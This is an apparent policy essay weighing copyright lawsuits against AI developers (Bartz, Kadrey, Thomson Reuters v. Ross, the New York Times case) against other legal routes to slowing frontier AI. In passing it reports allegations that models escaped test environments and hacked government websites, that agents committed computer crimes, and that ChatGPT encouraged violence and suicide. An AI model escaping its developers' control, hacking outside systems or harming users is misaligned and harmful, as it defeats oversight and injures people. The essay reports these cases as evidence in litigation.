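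Many researchers and start-ups get their text from Common Crawl, a small nonprofit that has copied more than 9.5 petabytes of the web. According to EFF, Stefan Baack of Mozilla found that developers had used Common Crawl's data for at least 64% of the language models published between 2019 and 2023. Common Crawl copied many of these pages over a decade ago, and EFF thinks it would be virtually impossible to find and pay all their owners.

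Libraries have sided with the developers in at least two cases. The Library Copyright Alliance's *Thomson Reuters and West v. Ross Amicus Brief* (2025) supported Ross's appeal, and the Internet Archive and Public Knowledge were among the co-signers. A month earlier, the Alliance backed Anthropic's request to appeal against the class action in *Bartz*.

Libraries can lose access without any change in the law. C4SIF's *Libertarian and IP Answer Man* (2025, since updated) quotes EFF complaining in March 2026 that news publishers had begun blocking the Internet Archive, which holds more than a trillion saved web pages. Courts didn't cause this, but it is an example of what the public loses when publishers tighten control.

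An AI safety advocate should give some of EFF's points more weight than others. EFF warns that licensing would make the AI market less "dynamic", which is roughly what the advocate wants. But the harm to search, scholarship and libraries would affect people who are not building frontier AI, so the advocate has to count it against backing the lawsuits.

The extent of that harm depends on how broadly a court rules. The journalist Timothy Lee, whom Mowshowitz quotes, warned against assuming that a defeat for OpenAI would outlaw all training on copyrighted works. He thought a court might be able to distinguish GPT-4's training from most other training. Safety advocates could answer part of EFF's objection by filing a brief that asks for such a narrow ruling.

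### Would artists benefit?

EFF agrees that creators have a "legitimate gripe", but it doesn't expect wider copyright to protect their jobs, and it expects publishers and record labels to keep most of the money. The writer Cory Doctorow, who advises EFF, compares giving creators new rights to giving a bullied child extra lunch money, which the bully will take.

EFF's evidence comes from the music business. Google reportedly paid one label more than $400 million for licences, and Spotify gave the major labels a combined 18% stake in the company. EFF says that labels and music publishers often failed to share such payments with musicians. This is a good reason to doubt that AI licences would help musicians under contract to a big label. The evidence is less relevant to an illustrator who owns the rights to her pictures and could keep whatever a developer paid.

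In *Copyright Should Not Protect Artists From Artificial Intelligence*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue that copyright exists to encourage new work, not to support artists. If the AI model Claude writes bad poems, they say, people will keep buying poems by humans, and if it writes good ones, the public no longer needs to protect poets in order to get poetry. They admit that the argument could fail in some cases, for instance if AI could outdo humans in every existing style but could not invent a new one.

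Some opponents of backing the lawsuits would rather give a basic income, paid from general taxation, to everyone who loses work to AI. Customer service workers are losing jobs to chatbots too, and they have no copyrights to sue over.

Goldstein is an AI safety researcher who used to work at the Center for AI Safety. The article concedes that making AI companies pay would slow them down and might make AI safer, but opposes it because everyone would wait longer for benefits such as a cure for cancer. It mentions the safety benefit only in passing and does not estimate it. Someone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction could accept everything the article says about poets and still want the delay.

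### What rightsholders reply

Currier (2025), in *AI and Copyright*, flatly rejects EFF's claim that expanding copyright "hurts everyone", arguing that free use gives rich companies an unfair advantage over the people who write the books and songs. Many artists agree. *Copyright and AI Policy Needs Precision, Not Panic* (Hogg and Garcia, 2026) reports that nearly 1,000 signed a New York Times advertisement in January 2026 calling generative AI "theft".

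Publishers say they are not attacking fair use itself. The Association of American Publishers' *Book, News, and Journal Publishers File Amicus Brief* (2026) describes fair use as a critical exception that does not cover unauthorised copying for AI training. The publishers filed that brief in August 2026 to support authors who are suing the AI company Databricks. The association's accompanying *Motion for Leave to File an Amici Curiae Brief* (2026) says that journal publishers want AI trained on their work only with "authorization, compensation, and attribution". If courts can limit fair use in the way the publishers want, search engines would face little legal risk, but scholars who train their own models would still need permission.

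Rightsholders also dispute that AI output is ordinary competition. In the Concord case, the Authors Guild and several publishers' groups argued that Anthropic was making money from content that displaces the works it had copied. The music publishers gave the example of Spotify, where each play of an AI song reduces other songs' share of royalties. EFF replied that the court should look at Anthropic's copying of lyrics, not at what its customers later do with Claude.

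EFF (2026) adds that rightsholders have a long record of false alarms. They once compared the video recorder to the Boston Strangler, but the recorder went on to create a rental market for films. However, this history is a poor guide to AI that can write songs, because video recorders could not make films.

Rightsholders have a partial answer to concerns about the cost of licensing. The writers who sued Anthropic, quoted in *Anthropic sued for copying books to train Claude*, pointed to the Copyright Clearance Center, which had recently started selling collective licences. A clearinghouse can license many works in one deal, which makes licensing realistic for books and journals, but it does not help with millions of old web pages whose owners nobody can identify.

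Newspapers may have the best claim to protection. In *Copyright & AI*, the writer Gwern argues that copyright should give no more protection than progress in science and the arts requires, and he sees little reason to protect artists' styles or most books from AI. But he worries about chatbots that fetch today's newspaper and summarise it, because readers who get the facts that way don't need to subscribe, and reporting could lose its funding. A court or legislature could address that harm by forbidding such summaries without restricting training, but this would do very little to slow frontier AI.

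## The case for other legal action instead

Some advocates welcome authors' lawsuits against AI developers but would spend their own money elsewhere. In 2023, a commenter replying to Remmelt Ellen's plan called the suits "great" and hoped they would slow the big companies. But creators might be content with fair royalties, or with a basic income and a share of the profits, and neither would make a dangerous model safer. The commenter proposed an indefinite global moratorium on frontier AI, thought that only this would solve both the creators' problem and the safety problem, and wanted any extra money to go towards it.

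Ellen considered a basic income unrealistic because AI companies lobby and avoid taxes, and he thought a global pause depended entirely on politicians and companies agreeing. The commenter replied that governments could limit the computing power and data used in training without the companies' agreement, then negotiate treaties with each other.

The commenter was right to worry about royalties, because Anthropic settled with the *Bartz* authors and went on building frontier models. Extra money for copyright suits also achieves less than it did in 2023, when Ellen knew of six class actions. By June 2026, the case-tracking website ChatGPT Is Eating the World had counted 121 suits against AI companies, the latest from 35 newspaper publishers (*Platkin firm joins the AI copyright lawsuits in representing newspapers*, 2026).

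A moratorium still needs a government willing to impose one. Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that Democrats won back Congress in November 2026 and are stressing the need to regulate AI, but Congress has not yet done so. Meanwhile, several groups have gone to court over safety or transparency instead of copyright.

### Defending a disclosure law

California's AB 2013, which xAI is challenging, has required developers since 1 January 2026 to publish a summary of their training data before offering a generative AI system to Californians. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the twelve topics a summary must cover. Developers must give the sources or owners of their datasets, the kinds and rough amount of data, and the dates of collection. They must also disclose whether they bought or licensed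 the data, whether it includes copyrighted works or personal information, and whether they used synthetic data. They don't have to list individual works, so an illustrator may learn which dataset to check but not whether her own drawing is in it.

xAI sued on 29 December 2025. It argues that California is forcing it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment, and is discriminating against it because of its views. It also calls the law unconstitutionally vague, and says that making it reveal trade secrets amounts to taking its property. Even a partial list of sources, it claims, could show rivals what data to collect. The summaries that developers have published so far make this hard to believe. xAI's own names only broad groups such as public internet data and third-party material. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were already working to comply.

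In March 2026 District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law during the case. The law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) quotes his reasoning that the summaries help people choose between xAI's model and a competitor's. He therefore treated them as commercial speech, which governments may regulate more freely than political speech.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, known as LASST, dated its brief in defence of the law 22 July, as the Knight Institute's archive entry for LASST's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) shows. The 29 signatories included Encode AI, an advocacy group, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who has long warned about losing control of AI. Lawrence Lessig, the founder of Creative Commons, signed too, as did child-safety groups and NAVA, an association of voice actors.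 In its press release, LASST compared the summaries to ingredient labels and drug warnings, which courts have upheld for decades. It also mentioned entertainment trade associations among its allies, so the brief united safety advocates with some of the people whose work trains the models.

AB 2013, California's training data transparency law, requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, which is little help in judging whether a model could escape human control. Safety advocates care about xAI's challenge to the law because other laws also rely on disclosure. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, called AB 2013 "modest on its face" but thought the suit worth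 following because it previews constitutional arguments against such laws.

The danger to SB 53 and RAISE depends on how sceptically the judges examine AB 2013. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* describes three possible standards:

- Strict scrutiny, which xAI wants. California would have to show a compelling interest and a rule closely fitted to it, and few disclosure laws would survive.
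- Intermediate scrutiny, which Bernal applied. California needs a valid interest in the information, but companies still have a fair basis for challenging similar laws.
- Rational basis review, which California and LASST want. This would leave states the most freedom to require disclosure.

LASST said that the ruling would have direct consequences for SB 53, RAISE and a similar Illinois law, SB 315. This is strictly true only of SB 53, because the Ninth Circuit's decisions don't bind courts in New York or Illinois, though judges there might follow its reasoning.

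The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November, and Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by 28 November, and the law remains in force. The same court's treatment of California's climate disclosure rules may indicate which requirements it will allow. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*, the court let California require companies to report greenhouse gases from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked rules on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk. A developer's summary of its own data looks more like the emissions reports the court allowed, while an assessment of catastrophic risk looks more like the financial risk reports it blocked. California could therefore win this appeal and still struggle to defend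 parts of SB 53.

Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer at LASST, expects the courts to favour California. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which also signed, put xAI's chances at "probably pretty low" but thought a defeat for California would be serious enough to justify the effort. If they are right, the brief may change little, for the same reason that another copyright suit may. California has its own lawyers, and Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a separate brief on the same side. A brief is cheap, but the larger limitation is that a win would not slow any developer, though it would keep disclosure available as a tool for later regulation.

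### Encode's brief in *Musk v. OpenAI*

Encode had already tried something more ambitious in December 2024, when it filed a brief supporting Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, who wanted a court to stop the company from restructuring as a more conventional for-profit business. Musk largely complained that OpenAI had betrayed the purpose for which he gave it money, but Encode was worried about safety. OpenAI had promised that if a careful project came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would stop competing with that project and help it. Encode argued that a company with stronger duties to investors would be less likely to keep that promise.

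In March 2025 the judge in Musk's lawsuit refused to block OpenAI's restructuring, which the company completed that October. In May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued too late. By then, OpenAI had also subpoenaed Encode.

Public officials secured some of what safety advocates wanted. Before OpenAI restructured, the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, obtained commitments that its nonprofit would keep authority over safety decisions. OpenAI needed the attorneys general not to object, which gave them bargaining power that neither Musk nor Encode had.

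### Chatbot injuries and consumer protection

State attorneys general have become some of OpenAI's most persistent opponents in court. Most of their complaints, like those of private plaintiffs, allege that ChatGPT has already harmed people.

The law firm of Matthew Platkin, a former New Jersey attorney general, filed a typical private case in March 2026. Redmond (2026), in *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms*, reports that the plaintiff is a 49-year-old woman from Pennsylvania who blames long conversations with ChatGPT for severe mental health problems. She accuses OpenAI and Microsoft of rushing the product to market without adequate safeguards. Explore New Jersey's *Former New Jersey Attorney General Matt Platkin Takes OpenAI to Court* places the case within product liability law, which holds manufacturers responsible for dangerous designs and missing warnings. The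 plaintiff wants damages, restitution and a court order for stronger protections.

The advocacy group Tech Justice Law had helped bring a dozen such cases before it filed four more in October. Developers could learn from these suits that skimping on tests is expensive. But OpenAI could satisfy an order about vulnerable users by improving its filters and warnings while it trained a more capable model. The suits would do more to reduce extinction risk if courts also held developers responsible for foreseeable dangers from autonomous systems, but most plaintiffs so far have suffered a different kind of harm.

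Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, summarise the main allegation as deception. The states argue that OpenAI called its products safe while ChatGPT encouraged violence, suicide and delusions. They also complain about AI agents that committed computer crimes, and Iowa has a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of such agents. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the states want financial penalties and an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they share human values.

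An order like that would address one of the safety movement's main fears, but most of the states' claims don't lead to it. Judges generally fit an injunction to the violation the plaintiff has proved. If a jury finds that OpenAI misled parents, a judge can forbid the misleading statements, but it is much less clear that the judge can forbid a research programme. Iowa's claim about testing agents is a better basis for limits on development. A payout seems more plausible than such limits. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that states won $942 million from Meta with a similar strategy, though 42 attorneys general took part in that litigation.

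Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June. The case spent part of the summer in federal court before a judge sent it back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Two weeks later, Florida sought faster action by requesting a temporary injunction against developing new models without independent guardrails. It argued that the defendants had "asked the government to tie them to the mast" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*), using Altman's support for a slowdown as evidence for the injunction. OpenAI answered that it wanted rules for the whole industry, "not just one company".

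Florida's motion was still pending in mid-November. In its response, OpenAI said it had paused training of its most capable models. The motion didn't cause the pause, which began eight days before Florida asked for the injunction. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October.

### A suit against frontier development itself

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued in a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new frontier models. The order they want is close to the moratorium that Ellen's critic had wanted. The plaintiffs are the consumer group Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI. Heat Initiative and the Alliance had also signed LASST's brief.

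Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs consider unlawful:

1. letting AI systems improve themselves recursively
2. developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence
3. deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
4. deploying systems that hack other people's computers
5. deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

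No American statute bans these practices outright, so the plaintiffs are using California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows suits over unlawful or unfair business conduct. They argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance by endangering public health and interfering with people's use of their property, such as computers.

A private plaintiff under this law must have lost money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat. In 2023 California's Supreme Court accepted that an organisation can qualify this way, which strengthens their position. The law doesn't provide for damages, but it allows injunctions, which suit plaintiffs who want the companies to stop.

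The plaintiffs' evidence includes warnings from the executives themselves, such as Amodei's estimate that the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" is about one in four. The plaintiffs also cite recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and attacked government websites.

The plaintiffs will probably not get a complete halt. Lawyers in Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* doubted that people could sue to prevent an AI catastrophe. Judges prefer to act on harm that has happened or is about to happen, rather than on a disputed forecast. California courts can also decline to issue injunctions under the Unfair Competition Law when a case depends on a question of complex economic policy that is better left to a legislature, and whether the United States should stop building frontier AI is such a question.

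A narrower order is more plausible. The hacking has already happened and has identifiable victims, so a judge could require secure testing or forbid releasing agents that attack outside systems, without deciding whether AI might end the world. Such an order would slow the companies much less than a ban, but they could not comply just by paying someone.

A court order could also reduce the antitrust risk for companies that want to slow down together. Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a September antitrust suit that accuses the four companies of coordinating a slowdown at the possible expense of paying subscribers. If a judge ordered the slowdown, the companies' compliance would be much harder to portray as a conspiracy.

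Bot Mutiny found no ruling and no formal response from any defendant on the day after the filing. Platkin represents the plaintiffs, and his firm also represents the 35 newspaper publishers in their copyright case.

### How the routes compare with copyright

| Route | Fit with the danger | Chance of success | Speed | Size of the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright suits | Poor: they concern consent and payment | Mixed | About a year to the *Bartz* settlement, nearly five to the *Ross* fair use ruling | Large sums, possibly costlier data |
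| Defending AB 2013 | Indirect: it protects a tool that safety laws use | Good | Appeal already argued | No delay, continued disclosure |
| Chatbot injury suits | Poor for extinction, good for careless releases | Uncertain, with strong facts in some cases | Probably years | Damages and better safeguards |
| State suits | Good for the claims about agents, poor for the rest | Fair for money, low for limits on development | No ruling on Florida's motion after seven weeks | Perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars |
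| The nonprofits' suit | Very good | Low for a halt, better for a narrow order | Probably years, unless the court grants early relief | A halt at five leading developers |

The ratings for fit and chance of success are subjective. Broadly, the more closely a claim addresses extinction, the less likely a court is to grant what the plaintiff wants. Copyright claims have an advantage because judges have statutes, precedents and a way to calculate damages, and don't need to form an opinion on superintelligence. The nonprofits are asking a judge to do something no American court has done.

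Despite that difference, someone who wants to reduce extinction risk could reasonably prefer the nonprofits' case, even with a much smaller chance of winning. A developer that loses to a group of novelists can pay them and continue. If it loses to the nonprofits, it has to change one of the practices that safety advocates fear, even if the judge grants only a small part of what the nonprofits asked for.

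None of the routes is reliably fast enough for someone who expects powerful AI within two or three years. The best hope is a preliminary injunction, which a court can grant before trial. Judge Bernal took about nine weeks to decide xAI's request for one, but he refused it, and the judge in Musk's case had also refused one. Copyright plaintiffs can request preliminary injunctions too, so speed is not a strong reason to prefer either copyright litigation or other legal action.

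The nonprofits' suit could block better cases later if an appeals court held that private groups cannot sue over a catastrophe that has not happened. Copyright suits mostly avoid this risk, because a defeat for novelists would not damage safety law. Advocates could limit the risk by concentrating on the hacking incidents and leaving the broader argument about superintelligence to Congress.

Safety researchers may also be more useful in these cases than in copyright cases. Publishers can hire economists to estimate lost book sales, and many engineers can test whether a model reproduces a novel. Far fewer people can explain to a judge how an agent escaped its test environment, or which precautions would have stopped it. A safety group with $100,000 could pay for that evidence in the nonprofits' case or in Iowa's, and it would be asking the court for the protection it wants.

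## Whether courts will restrict training on copyrighted work

In June 2025 two federal judges in San Francisco ruled that training a large language model on books was fair use. The biggest courtroom win for a rightsholder came in September 2026, against a defunct start-up whose software did not generate text. Judges have been much harder on developers for pirating books than for training on them, which is a problem for anyone who hopes that copyright will slow frontier AI.

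### *Bartz v. Anthropic*

Anthropic downloaded more than seven million books from pirate websites. It also bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. It kept the files in a central library and trained its model, Claude, on some of them. Three writers, led by the novelist Andrea Bartz, sued in 2024.

Judge William Alsup held that training was fair use because Anthropic was building a tool that writes new text, not a replacement for the books. He compared the writers' fear of a flood of competing works to a complaint that schools teach children to write well. He also allowed the scanning, since Anthropic had replaced each paper copy with a single digital one. But he held that the pirated library was not fair use, because Anthropic had meant to keep those books forever, including ones it might never train on, and could have paid for them.

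In a 2022 LessWrong discussion about funding artists' lawsuits, one reader predicted almost exactly this split between downloading and training. Anthropic settled after the ruling, so no appeals court reviewed it. Alsup noted that the case would have been different if Claude had been giving users copies of the books. Still, under his reasoning, a developer can train on any book it buys.

### *Kadrey v. Meta*

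Two days later Judge Vince Chhabria decided a suit by thirteen authors, including Sarah Silverman. Meta had downloaded their books from pirate libraries and trained its Llama models on them. Chhabria agreed that the training was highly transformative, but he thought Alsup had given too little weight to the harm to the market. He reasoned that a child who learns to write is nothing like a product that lets one person generate countless competing works. He expected rightsholders to win many such cases on the grounds of market dilution, and thought that training without permission would often be illegal.

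Meta won anyway, because the authors had mostly made two other arguments. They said Llama could reproduce their books, but tests produced no more than about 50 words from any of them. They also said they had lost the fees Meta would have paid for a licence. Chhabria rejected this as circular, since Meta would owe a fee only if its training was not fair use. The authors offered no evidence of lost sales from dilution, and Chhabria wrote that they had "failed to develop a record in support of the right" argument. He had not certified their proposed class action when he ruled, so the decision affected only the thirteen of them.

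Other writers could still win with better evidence. Chhabria thought AI was more likely to hurt sales of ordinary romance or spy novels than those of famous authors, so a good study would have to compare genres or kinds of author. But he also called it ridiculous to suggest that losing copyright cases would stop AI, because developers expect to earn billions or even trillions of dollars and will find a way to pay. Supporters of the lawsuits should take this view seriously because Chhabria has done more than any other judge to advance the market dilution theory.

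Market dilution also has prominent critics. Sag (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, argues that it describes a collective harm, which individual rights are poorly suited to address. Large numbers of AI-generated romance novels might hurt every romance writer, but no single writer could trace her losses to Meta's copying of her own novel.

### *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*

Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a database lawyers use to find court opinions. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, short summaries of the legal points in each opinion. Ross wanted to build a search engine that would answer plain-language questions with passages from those opinions. It hired a contractor to write about 25,000 training memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages graded from "great" to "irrelevant". The contractor's writers based many of the questions on Westlaw's headnotes because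 that was easy.

Thomson Reuters sued in 2020. In 2023 Judge Stephanos Bibas left fair use to a jury, but he later reversed himself and ruled for Thomson Reuters (Bibas, 2025). He compared the headnotes with the memos and found that the contractor had copied 2,243 headnotes so plainly that no reasonable juror could disagree.

On 29 September 2026, three judges of the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, upheld the decision for Thomson Reuters against Ross Intelligence. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026), published while the opinion was still under seal, reported that this was the first time a US appeals court had ruled on fair use in AI training. But in the opinion, since published as *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026), Montgomery-Reeves wrote for the court that the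 dispute was "no more than an ordinary copyright case". She stressed that Ross's AI was not generative and that Ross wanted to compete directly with Westlaw. Ross had advertised itself against Westlaw, and some law firms had switched to it.

Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, goes through the court's reasoning on each of the four factors:

1. Ross used the headnotes to help people find relevant law, which is what Westlaw uses them for. The court called this "minimally transformative, at best", even though Ross's customers never saw a headnote.
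2. The headnotes were published and mostly factual, which helped Ross slightly.
3. Ross had taken less than a tenth of one percent of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes. This did not help it, because it could have written its questions from the ten million free opinions it already had.
4. Ross was building a substitute for Westlaw in Westlaw's own market.

Rightsholders and their opponents both think the Third Circuit's ruling in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* could affect cases with different facts. Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026) takes the rightsholders' side. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls the decision a disservice to fair use. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, copyright lawyers expect other parties to test the reasoning almost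 immediately.

Of the court's reasoning, other courts are most likely to adopt its focus on the finished product. Under this approach, using copied work to train a model doesn't by itself give the developer a new purpose. A newspaper can use this argument against a chatbot that answers questions about the news. The argument is less useful to a novelist, because people use the same chatbot to fix spreadsheets and plan holidays, and very few use it instead of reading her novel.

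The court also wrote, "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying." Frontier developers have a better answer to this than Ross did, because most modern writing has no free substitute, whereas Ross already had one on its own servers.

Bibas counted harm to a potential market for training data, which almost any copyright owner could claim. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) says his ruling is likely to influence how other courts assess the market effects of AI training. According to Brinsa, however, the appeals court relied on Ross's plan to replace Westlaw. That reasoning is less useful to other rightsholders, because few authors can say that a language model is meant to replace their work.

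The Third Circuit's decisions bind federal trial courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands, but most of the important suits against frontier developers are in New York and California.

### The case against OpenAI

The next major ruling will probably come from Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan, who is handling the New York Times's suit against OpenAI and Microsoft together with similar cases from authors and other news publishers. The companies have asked for summary judgment, a decision without a trial, which a judge can grant only if the important facts are undisputed. The authors have filed their own motion. Publishers' claims cover 10.8 million works, and Stein had not ruled by 2 November, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

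PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026) summarises the publishers' reply. The publishers argue that OpenAI copied whole articles to bring news to readers, which is also the newspapers' purpose. They object to training and to retrieval, in which a chatbot fetches an article while answering a question. They also say that OpenAI's experts admitted the models did not need news articles to learn general language skills.

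That admission should help the publishers in court, particularly after the Third Circuit's remark about ease and necessity. But it is bad news for safety advocates, because if OpenAI's models don't need news articles, an order to stop using them would hardly slow OpenAI down.

The dispute over transformative use depends largely on a 2023 Supreme Court decision about Andy Warhol's portrait of the musician Prince. Warhol had based the portrait on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith, and his foundation later licensed the portrait to a magazine. The court held that this use was not transformative enough, because the photograph and the portrait both served to illustrate magazine stories about Prince. In its brief to Stein, the Copyright Alliance (2026) argues that this decision badly weakens the older cases OpenAI relies on. Sag replies that those cases still hold. He writes that for two decades courts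 have allowed technical copying that does not pass an author's expression on to a new audience, unless it seriously harms the market.

The publishers may do better on licensing than the authors did in California. In 1994 the Second Circuit, whose decisions bind Stein, ruled against the oil company Texaco for photocopying scientific articles for its researchers, partly because Texaco could have bought a licence through a clearinghouse. The Copyright Alliance says that a licensing market now exists for AI training and lists deals with companies such as OpenAI, Amazon and Stability AI. Sag argues that copyright owners have no right to control a market for transformative uses, and that a deal made to gain access or avoid a lawsuit does not prove that a wider market exists. He also thinks licensing content on the scale of the internet is impossible.

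His last point is the weakest, since a judge could require licences for newspapers without requiring them for every web page. But his first could decide the case, because if Stein finds that training is transformative, the publishers' lost licence fees may not count as market harm.

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, filed a brief supporting neither side. It thinks that training the models behind ChatGPT was probably fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not. A mixed ruling along these lines seems more likely than a clear win for either side. Stein might also leave some questions to a jury. If he restricted only fetching and reproducing web pages, OpenAI would have to change what ChatGPT shows people but could train its next model as before.

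### The government disagrees with itself

The U.S. Department of Justice filed its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) in the OpenAI litigation on 1 September, giving the federal government's views on a case to which it is not a party. The department cites the country's interest in a strong AI industry and urges Stein to treat training as fair use. Albanese's *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief* (2026) quotes the department's warning that compulsory payment would put American companies "at a competitive disadvantage".

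According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, the Justice Department wants courts to judge training separately from what a model later produces. If a chatbot prints a newspaper article, the court should deal with that output, not the training. The department also thinks competition from AI counts as market harm only if the output replaces an author's protected expression, for instance by being substantially similar to it. This would rule out most market dilution claims. IPWatchdog's *DOJ Sides with OpenAI, Warns Obstacles to AI Development Threaten National Security* (2026) quotes the department calling Chhabria's reasoning on market harm "deeply flawed".

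The Copyright Office took a different view in May 2025. It thought fair use would probably not cover a developer that took expressive works from pirate sites to make competing content when it could reasonably have bought licences. It also accepted that market dilution could count as harm, but said no court had settled the matter. Soon afterwards, the Trump administration tried to remove the Office's head, Shira Perlmutter. In June 2026 the Supreme Court let her stay while her case continues, so the Office may yet publish a final version of its report.

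Stein doesn't have to follow either of them. Ross told the Third Circuit about the department's statement, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*, but lost four weeks after the department filed it. The statement may carry more weight with Stein, because it concerns language models and the department wrote it for his case. But Fischer and Flynn (2026), in *Scoop*, report that the statement surprised key agencies, so it may not reflect the whole government's considered view.

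### Song lyrics, and whether Europe is stricter

Music publishers led by Concord sued Anthropic in October 2023 because Claude could reproduce their lyrics. Anthropic agreed to keep filters in place to prevent this. The publishers also asked the court to bar Anthropic from training on their lyrics during the case, but Judge Eumi Lee refused in March 2025. She found no proof of harm that money could not repair. She also declined to set the terms of a licensing market before anyone had decided whether training was fair use. The October 2026 briefs from Sag and the Copyright Alliance list no fair use ruling in the case among their authorities.

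The Munich Regional Court, by contrast, held in November 2025 that a model's weights themselves contained copies of song lyrics. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, had sued OpenAI over nine German songs whose lyrics ChatGPT would recite in response to simple requests. The court ordered OpenAI to stop storing and reproducing the lyrics and held the company liable for damages. OpenAI could appeal.

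GEMA's win supports Remmelt Ellen's view that copyright claims are stronger in the European Union than in the United States. The EU has no general fair use defence. Since 2019 it has had an exception for text and data mining, which anyone with lawful access to a work may use unless the owner has reserved the right in machine-readable form. The Munich judges decided that this exception covers analysing a text but not memorising it.

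However, the exception gives developers explicit legal permission to copy works for analysis, which they lack in America. A German photographer, Robert Kneschke, sued the nonprofit LAION for including his picture in a dataset for training AI, and a Hamburg court ruled against him in September 2024. The court relied on a related exception for scientific research, which owners cannot opt out of. A frontier developer would find that exception harder to use, but a nonprofit can collect data under it and then publish the dataset for companies to download.

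In *Like Company v. Google*, a Hungarian news publisher sued because Google's chatbot had summarised one of its articles. In April 2025 a Hungarian court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether training a chatbot counts as reproduction, whether the data mining exception covers it, and whether the provider is responsible for what the chatbot shows users. The Court of Justice's answers bind every court in the EU. If it ruled that the exception excludes commercial training, European rightsholders would have a far stronger claim than any US judge has given rightsholders.

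Location is a bigger obstacle, because copyright is national and most frontier developers train their models in the United States. In Britain, Getty Images sued Stability AI for training an image generator on its photographs, but dropped its main claim during the trial because it could not show that any training had happened in the country. It then argued that the model itself was an infringing copy that Stability had imported. The High Court rejected this argument in November 2025 because the model's weights did not store Getty's photographs. The judge found only limited trademark infringement, in images that reproduced Getty's watermark, but later gave Getty permission to appeal the copyright ruling.

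The British judge and the Munich judges may have disagreed partly because the evidence differed. GEMA could get ChatGPT to reproduce its song lyrics, while the British judge found that the model in Getty's case did not store copies of the photographs. So Ellen was right about some European claims, particularly those over memorised works and opt-outs. But a German court can't easily stop a training run in the United States. The EU's AI Act requires developers that sell general-purpose models in Europe to have a policy for respecting opt-outs, which could give European rules some reach abroad. However, regulators enforce that duty, and it is unclear how far a songwriter could rely on it in court.

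### What a winning plaintiff could get

A plaintiff who wins in the United States can usually expect damages. Statutory damages run from $750 to $30,000 for each infringed work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. At the minimum rate, OpenAI would owe $8.1 billion for 10.8 million works. The real figure could be much lower, because plaintiffs generally qualify for statutory damages only on works they registered in time, and the law treats all the parts of a compilation as one work. The news publishers want damages for each article, but if a judge counted, say, every 100 articles as one work, the minimum would fall to $81 million.

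An injunction is harder to get. The Supreme Court ruled in a 2006 patent case, *eBay v. MercExchange*, that winning does not automatically entitle a plaintiff to one, and courts have applied this to copyright too. The plaintiff has to show four things:

1. It has suffered an injury that cannot be undone.
2. Money would not be enough to make up for it.
3. The balance of hardship between the two sides favours an order.
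4. An order would not harm the public interest.

To prove market harm, rightsholders point to the many developers that pay for licences, but those licences also suggest that money is an adequate remedy, which weakens the case for an injunction. A songwriter who refuses every offer has a better claim to an injunction than a newspaper that already licenses its archive to Amazon. The Justice Department's national security concerns would also bear on whether an injunction serves the public interest. A court is more likely to forbid certain outputs, such as complete articles or lyrics, than to forbid training.

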